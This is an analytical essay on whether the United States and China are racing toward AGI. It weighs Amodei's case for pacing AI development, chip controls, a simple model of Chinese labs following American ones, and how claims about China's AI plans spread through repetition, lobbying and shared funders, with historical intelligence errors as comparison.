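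*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also welcomes the incident channel with China and wants further coordination, while "holding the line on export controls". In the model's terms, Amodei thinks the danger is very large and that falling behind would also do very great harm. That combination makes an assurance game possible and explains how he can fear a Chinese lead and still want both countries to slow down.

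In his two essays, he wants more time than he can get from the American lead alone. He believes an extra "year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Most measurements of the American lead fall between three and eight months. If strict chip controls added three to six months, as rough calculations suggest, the total would be 6 to 14 months, and only the top of that range exceeds a year. Any further time would have to come from an agreement with China.

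### Whether denial defeats the purpose

Chip controls make it safer for America to slow down, because China catches up less quickly, but they may also make China less willing to slow down. Amodei promises that a coordinated strategy would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Beijing could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place permanently. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected still tighter controls. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity.

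Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites FP Analytics, which warned in a March 2025 report that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how better models would lead to military domination.

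Even if denying China chips makes it try harder to race, it may still move more slowly with far fewer of them. Until the end of 2027, the loss of chips probably outweighs any extra effort. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. All three summits took place while controls were in force, so denial does not prevent talks.

But an agreement on pace depends on willingness. Denying China chips also makes a bargain harder, because access to chips is one of the few things America could offer in return for inspections. If the controls are fixed, as Amodei wants, American negotiators cannot trade them. He could reply that selling chips first would give away the lead that persuades China to negotiate. Bessent shares that view. The 2026 meetings do not favor either view, since China talked while it was behind but agreed to no limits.

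Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is a poor choice to set the industry's speed because it is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A proposal to slow down has the same weakness when it comes from the leading country. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi answering such a request by telling Washington to deal with its own AI if it is worried. That reply would be somewhat persuasive, because the incident that alarmed Amodei involved an American company's agents.

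### If China mostly follows

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese labs would continue at full speed after American labs slowed down. If Chinese labs mainly follow American ones, as many specialists think, an American slowdown would slow them too.

Let *L* be the American lead in months, and let *f* be the share of any American slowdown that passes through to China. The delay that America can afford before China draws level is then

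*L* / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0, this equals *L*, which is Amodei's limit. Suppose the lead is six months, *f* is one half, and American labs drop to half speed. Chinese labs then drop to three-quarters speed and take 24 months to catch up. Over those 24 months American labs make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain a year for safety work, double their original lead. If *f* were three quarters, they would gain two years.

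No one has measured *f*, but there is some evidence that it is well above zero. Chinese labs learn from published American methods and by distilling American models, a practice three American developers have reported. Chinese models have also stayed about the same number of months behind while American progress has sped up, so Chinese progress must have sped up too. We would see this pattern if Chinese labs were following American ones, but also if they were using AI to accelerate their own research.

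There are also reasons to expect *f* to be small or to shrink. Chinese labs would still have several months of existing American work to copy, though less would remain as they caught up. They can also do original research. Fudan University, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, says that China leads in AI patents and publications and that Chinese companies released 30 notable models in 2025 to America's 50. DeepSeek is already working on continual learning, and an American slowdown might let it move more researchers from catching up to original work of this kind.

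The kind of slowdown also matters. If American labs only delayed releases, Chinese labs would have less to distil, but American development would continue in private and the danger from it would remain. Slowing development itself would leave less for anyone to copy later.

### Ratings

**The premise that China will race whatever the United States does is unsupported.** Chinese companies and officials have reacted to American advances, which counts against the strict claim that US actions make no difference. But nobody has tested the case that matters, which is how China would respond if the United States slowed down and offered a limit that both countries could verify.

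**The claim that China would slow down if America did is also unsupported.** No Chinese official has promised this, and the Qiushi article on threats to human survival did not call for a slower pace. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons program after signing a ban that had no inspections, which shows the risk of relying on restraint that nobody can verify.

**The weaker claim, that China will not slow down while America keeps racing, is supported with caveats.** No leading Chinese lab has publicly slowed down out of caution, and Zhipu is planning models that train themselves. However, China has turned down some chips that would have helped it go faster, so it is not putting speed above everything else. The claim does not justify refusing a mutual slowdown, because it would also be true in an assurance game, where each side prefers to slow down if the other does.

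Three observations would test the strict premise:

- **A specific offer.** Washington could propose a limit on automated AI research, with equal inspections in both countries. If China refused after American labs had begun to comply, the premise would deserve a higher rating. A serious counteroffer would weaken it.
- **A real slowdown.** If the leading American labs slowed down for six months or more, private tests would show whether Chinese models kept improving at their old speed. Testers would need to allow for the American work that Chinese labs had not yet copied.
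- **Use of the incident channel.** If either government reported an accident that it could have hidden, that would be a small sign that it puts the shared danger above its position in the race.

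## Which claims spread by repetition

Many claims about China's AI plans reach the public third- or fourth-hand, so a claim that hundreds of people repeat may have only one source. Three claims that support the race argument have almost no independent evidence. The sceptics' main claim has more, though less than readers might expect from the number of articles.

### Altman's Chinese "Manhattan Project"

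Starting in 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials several times that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When the officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* repeats this account from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

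The claim therefore has no known source except Altman, and nothing public since then supports it. In March 2023, the director of the state-backed institute BIGAI was still asking for a national programme of that kind. Altman may have heard a garbled account of China's 2017 AI plan.

The rebuttal has also changed in the retelling. Landymore mentions one sceptical official, but *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Both were summarising the New Yorker article, so they count as one source. The podcast discussion of the article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) isn't independent confirmation either, because Farrow and Marantz reported the article.

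Altman made the claim in private, so it probably did little to create the public belief in a race. It may have influenced the officials who heard it, but there is no evidence that it led to any policy.

### The commission's recommendation

The second claim came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. According to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), the commissioners approved the annual report unanimously.

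One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence for this in the report, which is nearly 800 pages long, and found that it mentions AGI only where it recommends that America build it.

As evidence of a large Chinese effort in AI, the commission cites China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a plan to raise the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. It also describes military uses of AI. This is evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it has an AGI programme.

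Lovely also pointed out that the report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defines AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the text carefully, but they don't show what China is or isn't doing. Lovely's own evidence about China's aims was also thin, since it relied partly on the 2017 plan, which was seven years old by then. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

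In an online exchange, Lovely went further and argued that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese AGI programme was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. That would be a good argument if the recommendation had depended on a search for such a programme. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, gave Axios (2025) a different reason. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that it was ahead.

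Kuiken's argument was therefore precautionary. Preparing for a danger without proof that it exists can be sensible, but a recommendation made on that basis does not prove that China is racing.

News reports made the claims sound stronger. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* says Helberg highlighted China's "rapid advancements in AGI", which presents an alleged aim as an achievement. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributes an advisory panel's proposal to Congress.

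*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, then cited the recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essay as examples of "growing calls" for the government to get involved. Research for the report included interviews with over 100 specialists, but it examined how an American project could succeed or fail, not whether China has one.

The commission's own later research casts doubt on Helberg's claim. In a paper the commission published in March 2026, Luong writes that China is betting on widespread adoption rather than on a single breakthrough model. She also interprets the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI in its looser, "general-purpose" sense.

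### Wang's threefold figure

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation from spring 2026, repeats the figure but does not explain what spending it covers.

That omission matters because different measures lead to opposite conclusions. The table takes private investment from Stanford's AI Index, capital spending from estimates that Luong collected, and government research from the commission's 2024 figures.

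| What is counted | United States | China | Who spends more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $67 billion | $8 billion | US, about 9 times |
| AI capital spending, 2025, low estimate for China | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion | US, about 9 times |
| AI capital spending, 2025, high estimate for China | At least $350 billion | $98 billion | US, about 3.6 times |
| Government research in all fields, 2021 | $161 billion | $134 billion | US, 1.2 times |
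| The same, with a broader count of Chinese state money | $161 billion | $401 billion | China, 2.5 times |

The last row uses a Rhodium Group estimate that about 60% of Chinese science and technology funding comes from government-related sources, once tax incentives and off-budget financing are included. The American figure leaves out tax incentives, so the row exaggerates the difference. The row also covers all of science, not just AI.

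Wang may have meant government or military spending, for which a ratio of three is conceivable. But a listener who heard that China was spending three times as much on AI would not have guessed that the comparison might exclude nearly all the money American companies spend. Until someone identifies what Wang was counting, the claim's only source is Wang, whose company, Scale AI, was selling AI services to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million deal with it the year before.

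### Advisers and funders

Claims spread easily among people who have worked together. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking tools and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed chip controls the next year. According to Transformer, several officials who did the key work on them had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and at the White House science office.

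One was Jason Matheny, who had also worked for Schmidt's commission and later led RAND. Another was Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic. If CSET, RAND, Anthropic and a former Biden official all make the same claim about China, they may be drawing on the same few conversations.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the idea behind the controls changed as it moved through this network. AI safety researchers first saw chips as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it. National security officials were separately looking for technologies they could use as "choke points". In 2021 and 2022 the two ideas merged into a policy aimed at China. The essay is openly hostile to that policy. It also infers influence largely from careers and grants, but people who work together can also agree because they have all seen good evidence.

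Several of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping the race argument share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose investigation attacks the race argument, and it supports the journalism centre where the journalist who wrote the investigation worked. Transformer discloses both connections.

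These institutions do not always reach conclusions that help the race argument. RAND funds its programme on the geopolitics of AGI from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Kreps and colleagues include Fearon's argument that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike safe. At a 2024 hearing that Helberg co-chaired, CSET testified about China's AI investment and the factors affecting its growth. The commission's report cites a finding by Luong and two CSET colleagues that most of the funds China uses to steer money into strategic industries "fail to live up to their ambitions". Shared funding is a reason to count these institutions as fewer independent sources, but it does not reliably predict their conclusions.

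### Lobbying

Companies have cited competition with China in arguments about very different rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules.

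Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a trade group who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Facial recognition, copyright and safety testing have little in common except that companies wanted fewer restrictions in all three areas, and the companies would probably have wanted that even if China had no AI industry.

However, a company's motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite financial interests in chip controls and disagree about whether the controls help America, so one of them must be right despite its motive. Motives can also be hard to interpret. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now reported to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to promote his forecast, but also suggests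 that he believes it.

Claims that benefit the speaker are sometimes true. American AI companies have strong reasons to say that they lead China, and government testers in two countries have found that they do. Claims about China's plans for AGI are much harder to test, so the speaker's motive matters more in judging them.

### The sceptics' sources

The sceptics' best-known claim is that China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are not convinced AGI is near and all-important. One of the main statements of this claim is *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke for The Wire China. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target.

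Transformer's investigation reaches a similar conclusion but is not independent of that article. The investigation draws heavily on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and it ends with his description of a race towards decisive strategic advantage as a "dangerous fiction". It also quotes Kyle Chan, Matt Sheehan and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng. Chan and Sheehan often appear in this debate, as does Ng's colleague Brian Tse. A reader could easily find ten sceptical articles that all depend on the same few people.

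These specialists are still much better sources on China than Altman or Wang, because they study Chinese policy closely and anyone can check their main evidence, such as the absence of AGI from the AI+ plan and the lack of any move to bring the country's chips under central control. But they mostly rely on the same public record, so they could all be wrong if the leadership's private views differ from it.

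Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a "dangerous fiction," claiming that it is not real and warning that believing in it could make it real. Arbel and Tokson give the same warning.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has had this effect in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's view, reported second-hand. American advances in AI have probably influenced Beijing more than American speeches, but their effects are hard to separate. If false claims about a race can help start one, sceptics need to keep checking whether it has begun.

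The evidence shifted during 2026. In the spring, Transformer cited Zhipu's total fundraising of only about $2 billion as a sign of China's limited ambitions. DeepSeek has since raised $7 billion in a single round. The leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, Zhipu's letter to staff and the Qiushi article on an intelligence explosion also came out after Transformer's investigation.

Sheehan's comments show how a sceptic can respond. In the spring he told Transformer that the Party still thought about AI in "a very instrumental way", as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. By November he was pointing out how strong Qiushi's warning was. The sceptics are still right that no central AGI project is visible, but anyone who cites the 2025 article as a description of China today is repeating a claim without checking whether it is still true.

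### Earlier mistakes about rivals

Americans have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' weapons programmes.

| Case | What Americans believed | What was true | What corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might build one first | German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction | Captured papers, laboratories and scientists, 1944–45 |
| Missile gap | The Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s | It had about four ready to launch in 1961 | Satellite photographs, 1960–61 |
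| Soviet atomic bomb | It would probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest | The first test was in August 1949 | Radioactive dust collected after the test |

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. This was good evidence of ability and interest, but not of a crash programme, and in 1942 the German authorities decided against one. The Americans learned how little Germany had achieved when a scientific mission following the Allied armies read captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. By then the Manhattan Project was close to success, and it continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody followed.

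The missile gap claim came from sources on both sides that had reasons to exaggerate Soviet strength. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The correction did not stop the US build-up, which went on to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

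Repetition of a mistaken estimate made Americans too relaxed about the Soviet bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA was still circulating the estimate that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953. Analysts had overestimated how much a uranium shortage would delay the Soviet Union, and they did not know how much its spies had stolen. Fortune (2024) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees a similar danger in the poor security of American AI labs. Theft could make forecasts of Chinese AI too low, because a forecast based on China's chips would not account for a stolen model.

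These cases are famous because the estimates failed, so they cannot show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. In all three, physical evidence settled the matter when expert argument had not. Outside tests settle how capable Chinese AI models are, often within weeks of a release. Evidence about intentions is much harder to get. The closest thing to the Strasbourg papers is the unconfirmed DeepSeek transcript, which covers one company's plans, not the government's.
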